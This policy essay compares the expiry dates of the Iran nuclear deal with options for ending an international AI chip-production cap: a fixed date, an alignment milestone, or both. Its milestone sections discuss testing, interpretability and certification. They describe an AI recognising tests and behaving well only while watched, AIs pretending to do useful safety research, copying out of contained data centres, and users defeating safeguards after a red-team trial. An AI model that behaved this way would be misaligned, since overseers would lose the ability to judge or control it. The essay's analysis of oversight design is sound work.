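The JCPOA allowed Iran limited enrichment for 15 years, whereas the two proposed moratoriums would have allowed none. Iran would have gained less from waiting out a moratorium, because it could not have run centrifuges in the meantime and would have had a damaged industry to rebuild afterwards. Dubowitz's objection is therefore weaker against a complete halt than against the JCPOA, provided the halt also covers research and centrifuge manufacture.

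The proposed durations are also closer to the JCPOA's than they look. A five-year halt from 2026 would have ended in 2031, the same year as the JCPOA's limits on enrichment level and stockpile, and a twenty-year halt would have ended in 2046. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump suggested in a June interview that he would accept 15 years. Iran was open to a suspension but wanted a shorter one.

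This episode supports the defenders' view that permanent limits were out of reach. Iran had by then lost its main enrichment plants and been through two wars, yet it would still discuss only a temporary halt. This isn't proof, since the parties never reached an agreement and Iran may have been holding back a better offer. But Iran's position has hardly changed since 2015, and the American position has moved closer to it.

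### The 60-day memorandum

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June 2026. Its 14 paragraphs declared an end to the fighting, repeated Iran's promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The parties left enrichment to a final agreement, to be negotiated "in maximum 60 days extendable with mutual consent". Until that agreement, Iran would keep its programme as it was.

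Acton thought the text repeated the mistake of 2003. It did not define the status quo, so Iran could have dug out buried uranium and called the work environmental clean-up. The promise "to discuss the issue of enrichment" also did not commit Iran to any particular outcome.

The memorandum offered more cautious sanctions relief than the JCPOA. The United States promised to terminate sanctions as part of the final bargain, but according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), it would only waive them at first. The American licence for Iranian oil sales ran until 21 August, four days after the negotiating period was due to end. Kissinger and Shultz had objected in 2015 that Iran was getting permanent relief for temporary restraint. Under the memorandum, both the restraint and the initial relief were temporary, though some Democrats and Republicans still complained that Iran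 was getting too much up front.

The negotiators held two rounds of talks, in Lucerne on 21 and 22 June and in Doha a week later. Iran's foreign ministry said the Americans had set out their nuclear position in Lucerne but that the two sides had not discussed details. By then the ceasefire was failing. The United States struck Iran on 7 and 8 July over attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and on 8 July Trump said the memorandum "is over", according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). Another 13 nights of strikes followed.

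The 60 days ran out on 17 August. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that neither side announced an extension and that Trump ruled one out. The headline leaves out the meetings in Lucerne and Doha, but the two governments never began serious bargaining over enrichment. An extension needed the consent of both parties, and by August neither saw anything in the memorandum worth prolonging.

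Contacts since then have produced nothing firm. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, dealt indirectly with the American envoy Steve Witkoff in New York in September. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that enriched uranium would not leave the country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 5 December Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations and said they could resume once Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). No agreed limit on Iran's enrichment is in force, and nobody has settled how long the next one would last.

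### The test that never took place

The deal collapsed before anyone could learn whether its expiry dates were a mistake. Learning that would have required Iran to comply until January 2026, follow the leaked plan until 2029 and then choose how fast to build after 2031. Iran might have expanded to 190,000 SWU a year, the goal Ali Khamenei had set. It might also have found that Russian fuel was cheaper, or accepted a longer limit in exchange for the end of American sanctions.

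The record does weaken the idea that Iran needed legal permission to expand, since it openly enriched uranium to 60 percent while the limit was still 3.67 percent. Permission would have mattered more for other countries. The Europeans could keep their sanctions in 2023 and trigger snapback in 2025 because Iran was plainly in breach. If Iran had complied for 15 years and then installed the same machines in 2032, they would have had no breach to cite, and the nine votes in the Security Council would have been much harder to find. The critics' legal claim therefore holds in a narrower form, that legal permission would have made Iran's expansion harder to respond to.

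The United States kept more leverage after the 2016 sanctions relief than critics of the deal had expected. Within about a year of leaving the deal, it cut off most of Iran's oil exports without help from the UN. But this pressure did not lead to longer limits on Iran's nuclear program, and it was followed by shorter breakout times and then war.

That sequence is the best evidence for the defenders, who had said that the alternative to expiring limits was no limits. Sherman's remark that without the agreement "year 15 would begin today" was roughly right, though a few years early. Supporters of the withdrawal answer that Iran took its most dangerous steps in 2021 and after, when the Biden administration was enforcing oil sanctions less strictly. The timing of the 60 percent enrichment fits that account, but the growth of the stockpile fits it less well, because the stockpile had already reached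 twelve times the limit in November 2020, at the height of Trump's pressure.

These years are not a clean test for either side. Iran left the limits after another party had broken the deal, and it had a reason to build up uranium that it would not have had in 2015, which was to trade the uranium for the sanctions relief it had lost. If Congress had rejected the deal at the outset, it would have faced an Iran with a larger stockpile and more installed centrifuges, but with less experience of advanced models and with UN sanctions still in place.

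Einhorn's distinction between being able to build a bomb and deciding to build one also held up for a time. Iran was within weeks of having enough material for a weapon from at least early 2023 until June 2025, and it is not known to have built one. But that is only two and a half years, and the critics worried about a breakout time of days that would have continued indefinitely after 2031.

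## The view that a chip cap should last until alignment conditions are met

The JCPOA's negotiators settled on durations of 10 and 15 years by bargaining, but they could calculate how each limit affected breakout time. Nobody can make a similar calculation for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers therefore want governments to raise or lift a cap on AI only after developers meet an alignment milestone, a stated condition about the safety of advanced AI, instead of on a set date.

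### Why any date is a guess

If a cap exists to give researchers time to solve alignment, it should last as long as they need, and nobody knows how long that is. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog and warns that some plans would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might be too short, though it might reduce the risk substantially.

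In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay AI by no more than a year. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's own assumptions, not measurements. Without any safety research, the most advanced system in this scenario would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. With every chip assigned to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them together at least 17.2 months. That is within the 30 months the regulator allows, which is the 18 months development would take at full speed plus the year of delay.

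The result depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan points out nobody has measured. At half the assumed productivity, the work would take 34 months and miss the deadline. At a tenth, it would take more than 14 years. Governments that write a date into a treaty have to choose it without knowing which of these cases applies.

Supporters of a milestone add that ending a cap too early would be a worse mistake than keeping it too long. A long cap delays the benefits of AI, and some people die of diseases it might have cured, but nobody can correct the mistake if an early end leads to human extinction. The strength of this argument depends on how likely extinction is. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance at around 10 percent, while someone who thought it was one in a million would worry more about the delay.

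### MIRI's terms

Article XV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes the treaty "of unlimited duration". The parties hold a review conference every three years, but they don't have to reauthorise the treaty for it to continue. Amendments, like a production limit, need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place against the other's wishes.

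The same veto could stop a chip cap from starting. China, for example, could join the treaty and then refuse every production figure the United States proposed. The head of the treaty's technical body can use an emergency power to change some rules for 30 days without waiting for the council, but that power covers the limits on training runs, cluster size and research, not chip production.

The draft also does not specify how long a limit on "total annual production" would last once the council had agreed on one. If the council had to agree on a new figure every year, the cap would lapse the first year it failed to, even though the treaty would continue. If each figure stood until the council replaced it, one government could keep it in place indefinitely by blocking a new one. Anyone who wants the cap to last until researchers solve alignment would have to write the second rule into the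 text.

A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger, which is standard treaty language, but the other terms are much stricter than usual. The party has to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, under supervision, or disable them permanently. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if it tries to build superintelligence. MIRI explains that the countries in the agreement would hold most of the world's AI hardware, so one that left would be unusually dangerous. The JCPOA didn't require a party that left to give up its equipment, and Iran kept its centrifuges when it abandoned the limits.

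A great power seems unlikely to comply with the surrender terms. If the United States withdrew, it would have to disable its own data centres and advanced fabs just after deciding that its supreme interests were at stake. Scher and colleagues concede that they could not readily find a precedent for these terms, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These would disable chips but not fabs, so a country that kept its fabs could try to make new chips without the locks.

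### The conditions for lifting restrictions

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems in their field. Experts would need to agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and they would need to have set up a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

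Scher and colleagues describe the details of these conditions as open to debate. The conditions are in the paper that accompanies the draft, not in Article XV, so under the draft the restrictions would end when the United States and China agreed to end them, whether or not the conditions had been met.

A shorter and better-known proposal takes the same approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 71,390 signatures. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,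 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The statement and MIRI's list both require agreement among experts. The statement also requires public support, which is not on MIRI's list, and leaves out misuse controls and the joint project. Neither has an end date or specifies who decides when the conditions are met.

Measures of public support depend heavily on the question asked, as the institute's own poll shows. In that poll, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from the poll, because a person can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. A treaty would also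 have to specify whether support in one country was enough.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. Another, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings, because a safety requirement that developers can't meet would amount to a ban.

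### What a milestone would have to do

Drafters of an alignment milestone would have few treaty precedents. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of the treaties' termination clauses cover countries that want to leave early.

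Finke grades several ways of ending or relaxing an AI agreement on criteria including accuracy (how well a condition tracks the real danger) and verifiability (how easily everyone can tell it has been met). A fixed date scores low on accuracy and high on verifiability, while progress in safety research and other preparations scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. The grades are one researcher's judgement, but there is a real trade-off between accuracy and verifiability.

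The JCPOA's closest equivalent to an alignment condition was the IAEA's Broader Conclusion, but that would have been a finding about nuclear material that already existed. Certifying an alignment milestone requires predicting how AI systems will behave when they are more capable than any tested so far.

Even if one developer proves that its own system is safe, raising a cap on chip production would make more chips available to every developer, including those that don't use the same methods. A milestone for raising the cap therefore has to cover what other developers will do with the chips. MIRI's conditions on misuse and a joint project are meant to do this.

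### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that developers present one at formal checkpoints before they move to the next stage, overseen by a board of technical experts whose decisions are binding. The AI Futures Project wants outside assessors to estimate the risk from each company, and governments to cap that risk at, for example, 1 percent a month.

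There is little evidence that such estimates would be reliable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's figures, in which a safety-case regime cuts the chance of catastrophe during the transition to advanced AI from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Those figures are judgements in a worked example, and 40 percent would still be a very high risk to accept. The monthly limit on risk also allows more danger than it seems to, since a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 45 percent over five years. Nobody can check the estimates against experience, because an assessor who put the monthly risk at 1 percent and another who put it at 0.01 percent would both seem right for as long as nothing went wrong.

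A developer can game a safety case most easily by leaving things out, because it writes the case, chooses the evidence and knows the system better than any assessor. Officials may not push back much, either. The AI Futures Project listed decision-makers approving safety cases because they want the project to succeed as one way its own plan could fail.

Safety cases are more convincing when they rely on physical containment. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes AIs as capable as top human experts working in sealed data centres, with connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. Inspectors can measure connection speeds. But the essay accepts that containment would not hold a superintelligence, so such a safety case could justify raising a cap by a limited amount but not abolishing it.

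### Independent tests

A milestone could also require that outside testers try and fail to make a system misbehave. Finke describes a 2025 trial that shows how misleading a pass can be. Testers with strong incentives spent 3,000 hours in total trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. Many succeeded on some of the ten test questions, but none succeeded on all ten. The developers then opened the system to the public, and within five days several people had gotten harmful answers to all ten.

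If a treaty had required only that no tester defeat all ten safeguards in 3,000 hours, the developers would have met the milestone, and the public would have shown within a week that it was worthless. An open test is harder to pass, so certifiers learn more from it, but it still covers only the attacks people have thought of so far.

Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body would do the testing, so developers would not assess their own work. It would share everything it learned with the United States and China. To protect sensitive information, other governments might receive only a summary of the results, in which case they would have to accept a certificate without seeing the evidence for it.

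Developers could game the tests by training a system on likely questions, or by adding a filter that blocks those questions without changing the system itself. A capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Finke considers a milestone based on the absence of AI-related incidents, and warns that people who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause some. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a condition of no incidents might never be met even without sabotage.

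### Looking inside the system

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI system does from its internal workings. If they succeeded, they might detect a dangerous goal hidden behind a system's good behaviour. No outside test can rule out such a goal. Finke suggests a milestone that would require researchers to explain a capable system's outputs completely in terms of "features", the separate concepts it uses in its calculations.

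The science is not yet ready to show that alignment conditions have been met. Finke reports that researchers have no agreed, precise test of whether an explanation of an AI system is complete. Scher and colleagues say that researchers can sometimes identify and activate individual features, but that most of what happens inside these systems remains opaque. A mathematical proof that a system obeys its safety rules would be stronger evidence, but Finke notes that many developers treat systems with such proofs as out of reach.

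Certifiers would also need full access to a system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies guard their weights closely, and an American company is unlikely to give them to Chinese inspectors. Without a standard, a developer could explain most of a system's behaviour and dismiss the rest as noise, even though the unexplained behaviour might be dangerous.

One remedy is to test the inspectors. *Introducing Plan A* describes researchers building deliberately misaligned systems under tight control to study them. A certifying body could hide similar faults in copies of a system and count how many the inspectors found. This would give the body a numerical result, which it wouldn't get by demanding a complete explanation. But planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

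### A sample clause and a disputed result

A clause that combined these methods might read as follows.

> The annual ceiling on AI chip production stays in force until the Certification Panel finds that an AI system of the agreed capability has met three conditions: (a) testers have failed to obtain any prohibited behaviour in 5,000 hours of closed tests and 60 days of open tests; (b) inspectors have found at least 95 percent of the faults that the Panel hid in copies of the system; and (c) two teams of assessors, one chosen by the United States and one by China, have each put the yearly risk of losing control of such systems below 0.1 percent. A finding requires nine votes from the Panel's twelve members, of whom the United States and China each appoint six. Each finding raises the ceiling by half.

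Suppose an American company submits a system. It passes the closed tests, and the inspectors find 97 percent of the hidden faults. On day 40 of the open tests, someone gets it to explain how to make a dangerous virus. The company fixes the flaw within a week and asks to resume at day 40. The Chinese panel members reply that the repaired system is a new one and that every test has to start again.

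The clause doesn't settle this, because it doesn't define "system". If every repair restarts the tests, a company that fixes flaws promptly may never get through 60 days. If repairs don't restart them, the panel will certify a final version that nobody has tested. Drafters could compromise by requiring only the open tests to restart after a small repair, and all of them after retraining.

Suppose that the company eventually passes both tests, but the American assessors put the yearly risk at 0.05 percent and the Chinese assessors put it at 2 percent. No experiment can show who is right. The Americans suspect that China is using its estimate to hold back a rival, and the Chinese suspect that the American team was too lenient with its own company. The vote doesn't settle the dispute, since nine votes require at least three from each side, so the ceiling stays where it is.

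Better drafting can fix most of the problems with (a) and (b), but it can't fix (c), the only condition that directly addresses the danger. Deleting (c) would make the clause easier to verify but would allow the ceiling to rise based on tests that a dangerous system might pass. The third paragraph limits the damage from a mistake, because a wrong finding would raise the ceiling by half instead of removing it.

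### Whether the conditions amount to a permanent ban

One objection is that a condition nobody can certify, combined with a veto on lifting the limits, amounts to a permanent ban. Some people would accept one. The AI Futures Project calls a complete and permanent pause "Plan S" and argues against it, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*.

*Introducing Plan A* argues that governments should plan on a delay of decades at most, mainly because the agreement would probably collapse before anyone had used the time well. It cites the START treaties, the last of which expired in 2026, and the JCPOA, which "barely made it two years". The JCPOA is weak support, since it had end dates and the United States left anyway. The essay adds that a country might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, which could give it a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade, and that training dangerous AI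 will keep getting cheaper. It also argues that a very long delay has dangers of its own, because AI could help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Gan reaches a much shorter limit in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the paper's model, two rivals keep to a pause only while each would have time to respond if the other cheated. That time shrinks as their stocks of computing power grow, because a cheater with more chips catches up faster. In the main example, the pause stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months. If both countries also do verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Gan also calculates that the necessary safety work would take at least 34 months if research were half as productive as assumed. A pause with no end date could therefore fail before researchers finished that work.

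But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. A chip cap would slow that growth, so the objection is stronger against a pause in training alone than against a pause combined with a chip cap.

Supporters of conditions also reply that governments can respond to partial progress by relaxing a cap in steps, as Finke proposes for limits on training. They add that if nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, the cap should stay. That second argument persuades people who think extinction is a serious possibility. Others will ask why developers should have to prove that their systems are safe when nobody has proved that they are dangerous, and more precise conditions would not settle that disagreement.

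### Pressure on the certifiers

Whoever certified a milestone would control the growth of one of the world's most valuable industries. Finke expects companies to spend heavily to meet the conditions, whatever the purpose of those conditions, and others to spend money to keep the limits in place.

MIRI's draft only partly protects its technical body from political pressure. The council, which acts by consensus, appoints the director-general for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Neither government alone could dismiss the director-general, but either could block a second term, so a director-general who wanted one would have reason to please both. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

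The IAEA's record in Iran is somewhat encouraging, since its inspectors kept confirming Iran's compliance while President Trump was preparing to leave the deal. But those inspectors could weigh uranium, and certifiers of alignment would have no evidence as definite to cite when a government disputed their findings.

Finke raises the opposite problem, that governments may refuse to join an agreement if a council of experts can overrule them. A country's leaders might care more about unemployment than about runaway AI, or accept more risk than the experts would. Finke therefore wants the parties to approve conditions proposed by a new organisation. Drafters could also have technical staff report test results and governments decide publicly how much risk to accept. Industry would still put pressure on politicians, but they could not blame the experts for the decision.

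### AI that does the alignment research

AI systems might also do the alignment research themselves and meet the conditions within a few years. Gan cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

If that is right, it is a stronger objection to a fixed date than to a milestone. If a solution were found in year 3, a 15-year cap would continue for more than a decade afterward, whereas a cap tied to a milestone could end once the certifiers were satisfied.

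Scher and colleagues doubt that a solution will come so easily, because the first AIs able to do this research may not be good enough at it, more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and either kind might be misaligned. The treaty they propose would rule out most of this work anyway, because its limit on training runs would leave researchers with only older models and small new ones.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, by contrast, the United States and China raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, stop at the level of top human experts, and set billions of AIs at that level to work on alignment. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that some of them might only pretend to do good research, so the AIs' first task would be to help humans find out which of them to trust.

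A strict cap limits the tools that might help researchers meet the conditions for lifting it, while a loose one lets developers build systems that may already be dangerous. Governments could reserve part of the permitted chip production for alignment research, but inspectors would then have to distinguish that work from research that makes AI more capable, which uses the same chips.

People also disagree about whether the AI Futures Project's plan has an end date. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Gan models it as a five-year pause from 2035. *Introducing Plan A* treats 2040 as a guess about when humans will be certain that their AIs are aligned. It says the AIs should then have until 2100 if they need that long to make superintelligence safe. On this reading, the plan ends when developers meet the alignment condition, not on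 a fixed date.

### The later or the earlier of a date and a milestone

A treaty could use both a date and a milestone, and when the cap ends would depend on which one controls. The JCPOA tied sanctions relief to a fixed date or the Broader Conclusion, whichever came first. The table shows when a chip cap would end under four rules if the date were year 10.

| What happens | Date only | Milestone only | Earlier of the two | Later of the two |
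|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiers correctly approve in year 4 | Year 10 | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 10 |
| Certifiers correctly approve in year 18 | Year 10 | Year 18 | Year 10 | Year 18 |
| Certifiers never approve | Year 10 | Never | Year 10 | Never |
| Certifiers wrongly approve in year 3 | Year 10 | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 10 |

Under an "earlier of" clause, the milestone can end the cap before year 10 but cannot extend it past then. For someone worried about misaligned AI, that is worse than a date alone, because a mistaken approval could end the cap in year 3. A country that wanted to race could ignore the milestone and prepare its fabs for year 10, much as critics feared Iran would prepare for 2031. The clause suits a government that mainly fears a cap that never ends.

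A "later of" clause protects against both alignment taking longer than expected and certifiers approving too early. If the certifiers wrongly declared in year 3 that the conditions were met, other researchers would have seven years to find the mistake, provided the treaty let the certifiers withdraw their approval. Companies would also gain little by pressuring the certifiers in the early years. However, the cap might last six years longer than necessary, or forever. A shorter minimum term, such as three years, would reduce the unnecessary delay but not the risk of a permanent cap.

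The United States and China might accept a "later of" clause more readily than Iran would have, because the cap would bind both of them and protect each from the other. The United States would give up more, since it leads in AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would lose that lead under their proposed treaty.

Finke recommends a term closer to a fixed date. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The extension would also need their agreement, so a government that wanted to resume the race could reject both the conditions and the extension and wait for the five years to run out. Under a "later of" clause with a joint panel, a government that wanted to keep the cap could keep it by having its panel members vote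 against every certificate.

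## The view that a chip cap should end on a date unless renewed

Few authors have argued for a cap on chip fabrication that ends on a set date. Finke's plan, which has a five-year term, comes closest, but it concerns limits on AI training. The case for a set date therefore rests mostly on research about treaties and temporary laws, and on what happened to earlier arms agreements when they expired.

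The strongest argument for an end date is that a dated cap may be the only kind the United States and China would sign soon. Neither can know how much a cap will harm its interests in ten years, and either could use a veto to keep the other bound by a permanent one. With an end date, a badly designed cap expires on its own, and both governments can renew a cap that still makes sense after reviewing the latest evidence.

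### Why most treaties have end dates

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), finds that the typical international agreement has a finite term. More than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones do. As she explains in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), her data come from a random sample of 234 agreements in the UN's treaty series, dating from 1925 to 2004. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, cites her finding that about half of security treaties have limited terms, averaging five years.

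Koremenos (2005) explains end dates as a response to uncertainty. A government knows roughly what a treaty will bring it at first, but later changes in technology, prices or politics could turn a gain into a loss. A cautious government may then refuse a permanent treaty even if it expects to benefit on average. An end date limits how long a bad outcome can last, but the parties then have to negotiate again. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* concludes from a formal model that finite terms should be more common when uncertainty is high and governments dislike risk, and less common when negotiating again is a heavy burden. The paper's sample strongly supports the prediction about uncertainty.

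The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is the agreement in her work that most resembles a chip cap. It gave each exporting country a quota in order to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. They settled on a limited term followed by renegotiation. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. China is still building up its chip industry, much as the African producers were expanding their coffee output, so it would probably refuse a permanent quota based on its present output.

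Koremenos counts the end of the coffee quotas as a success on the grounds that the problem they addressed had gone away, which seems generous. The members had renegotiated successfully three times, but then failed to agree on new shares, the question renegotiation was meant to settle. The quotas collapsed in July 1989, and coffee prices fell by about half within months.

In her earlier model, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, governments gain from renegotiating because they learn how an agreement is working, but they learn less when results vary for unrelated reasons. Five years under a chip cap without a catastrophe might mean that the cap worked, that the danger was never great or that everyone was lucky. The parties would therefore learn much less about whether they needed the cap than about what it cost them.

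An end date may also speed up the talks. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as finite-term and other short-term agreements. This is a correlation, and harder subjects might cause some of the delay. Still, governments bargain harder over terms they expect to be permanent. AI is advancing from month to month, so an extra year or two of talks could matter more than the exact length of the cap.

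### What temporary laws show

Legal scholars have studied the same choice in domestic law. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. A legislature can repeal a permanent law or renew a temporary one, but passing anything takes so much effort that the default often stands. Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, about which lawmakers know little at first.

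One argument for an end date is that it makes mistakes easier to correct. In the first session of the US Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that if a law on import duties had no end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. Similarly, if lifting a chip cap required unanimous consent, any one party could keep it in place. But an end date corrects only a cap that is too strict or has lasted too long, not one that ends before researchers have solved alignment.

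The US Constitution allows Congress to fund an army for only two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton wrote that this would require legislators to debate regularly whether to keep one. But according to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, legislatures rubber-stamped most of the sunset laws that American reformers promoted in the late 1970s. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that end dates don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

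Other evidence suggests that the details of the clause matter. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary Israeli laws it examined did expire. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which covers about 60 years of data from American states, finds that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and legislators have to vote for renewal. This finding is more plausible than the paper's main estimate, a 27 percent rise in output per person within ten years, which is hard to believe and shrinks when the comparison excludes poorly matched states.

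Researchers also disagree about whether a sunset clause wins votes. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) estimated that a clause raises a bill's chance of passing the US Congress by 60 percent on average, and by about 20 percent for bills that actually had one. To separate cause from effect, they used the number of children each legislator had as a source of chance variation in whether a bill included a clause. This method works only if family size is not otherwise connected to a bill's success, which is difficult to check.

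In an experiment reported in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) showed 1,639 American adults proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance. The laws had no end date, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Neither kind of end date raised overall support. Liberals became more willing to accept conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal ones. If governments behaved similarly, an end date might win over one side but not the other. However, ordinary adults reading about health policy are a poor guide to how Chinese and American negotiators would behave, and the treaties Koremenos studied are better evidence.

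### AI proposals that give a number of years

Most AI proposals that specify a length of time don't use it as an expiry date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The first phase of A Narrow Path, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, which is a target for how long the measures should hold.

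Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban with no end date on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. Members would review the threshold at least once a year, and a new agency could lift it given compelling evidence that the agency could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The yearly review would provide some of the scrutiny that supporters of an end date want, but the ban would continue if members failed to agree.

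The AI Futures Project's Plan A also doesn't set a term that governments would have to renew. The news site Semafor describes a pause of a couple of years, and Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade in their introduction to the plan. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, told Axios that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. If they are right, a cap with a five-year term would need several renewals in a row, so the record of past renewals matters a great deal.

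### The NPT: 25 years, then no end date

The first American and Soviet drafts of the NPT had no end date either, and America's European allies objected. A German official told the Americans that the treaty might stop German industry from keeping up with modern technology, and Switzerland argued that nobody could make a permanent commitment in a field that was changing so fast. Italy's delegate compared an unlimited treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. *The Continent of International Law* notes that governments were still negotiating the treaty's duration six years after talks began.

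Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew itself for every country that did not leave. As Onderco recounts, the Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and the negotiators settled on a 25-year term. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The clause did not let the conference end the treaty, so it was a weak sunset clause from the start.

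By 1995 the Europeans had changed their minds. The United States had given them military help and security guarantees, and several had decided that nuclear weapons were undesirable. This fits Koremenos's theory, since a trial period gave doubtful governments time to learn how the treaty would affect them. Resistance now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, because the nuclear powers had done so little to disarm. Critics suggested a conditional extension or a series of fixed terms, with each new term either requiring a vote to start it (the "green-light" version) or starting automatically unless a majority voted to stop it (the "red-light" version).

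More than 100 of the treaty's 178 members sponsored an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote in May 1995. In return, the other members got stronger review conferences, a promise to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996 and a commitment to negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs. The conference also passed a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

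Governments finished the test ban treaty on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The other two promises remain unfulfilled. The countries that had agreed to drop the NPT's end date could no longer withhold renewal, so they had little means of enforcing the bargain. The NPT has lasted, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the extension was a success for the nuclear powers. A government that expects to make concessions under a chip cap might conclude that it should never trade away the end date.

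### New START: one extension, then nothing

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect on 5 February 2011. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for ten years. The two governments could agree to extend it once, by up to five years.

In 2020 the Trump administration set conditions for extending New START. It first wanted China to join the talks, and later wanted Russia to freeze its whole stock of warheads, including short-range ones that the treaty did not cover. The United States and Russia still had no agreement when Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. Biden offered the full five-year extension without conditions, and the two governments completed it on 3 February, with neither making concessions. If the American election had gone the other way, the treaty might well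 have ended that week.

The extension of New START kept the treaty's numerical limits in force, but inspections, which had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty had no provision for a second extension, and it ended on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

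It is too soon to say whether the arsenals will grow as a result, but both countries could quickly load stored warheads onto existing missiles. The drafters of a chip cap could easily avoid one of New START's problems by allowing any number of renewals, but they could do little about who holds office when a renewal comes due.

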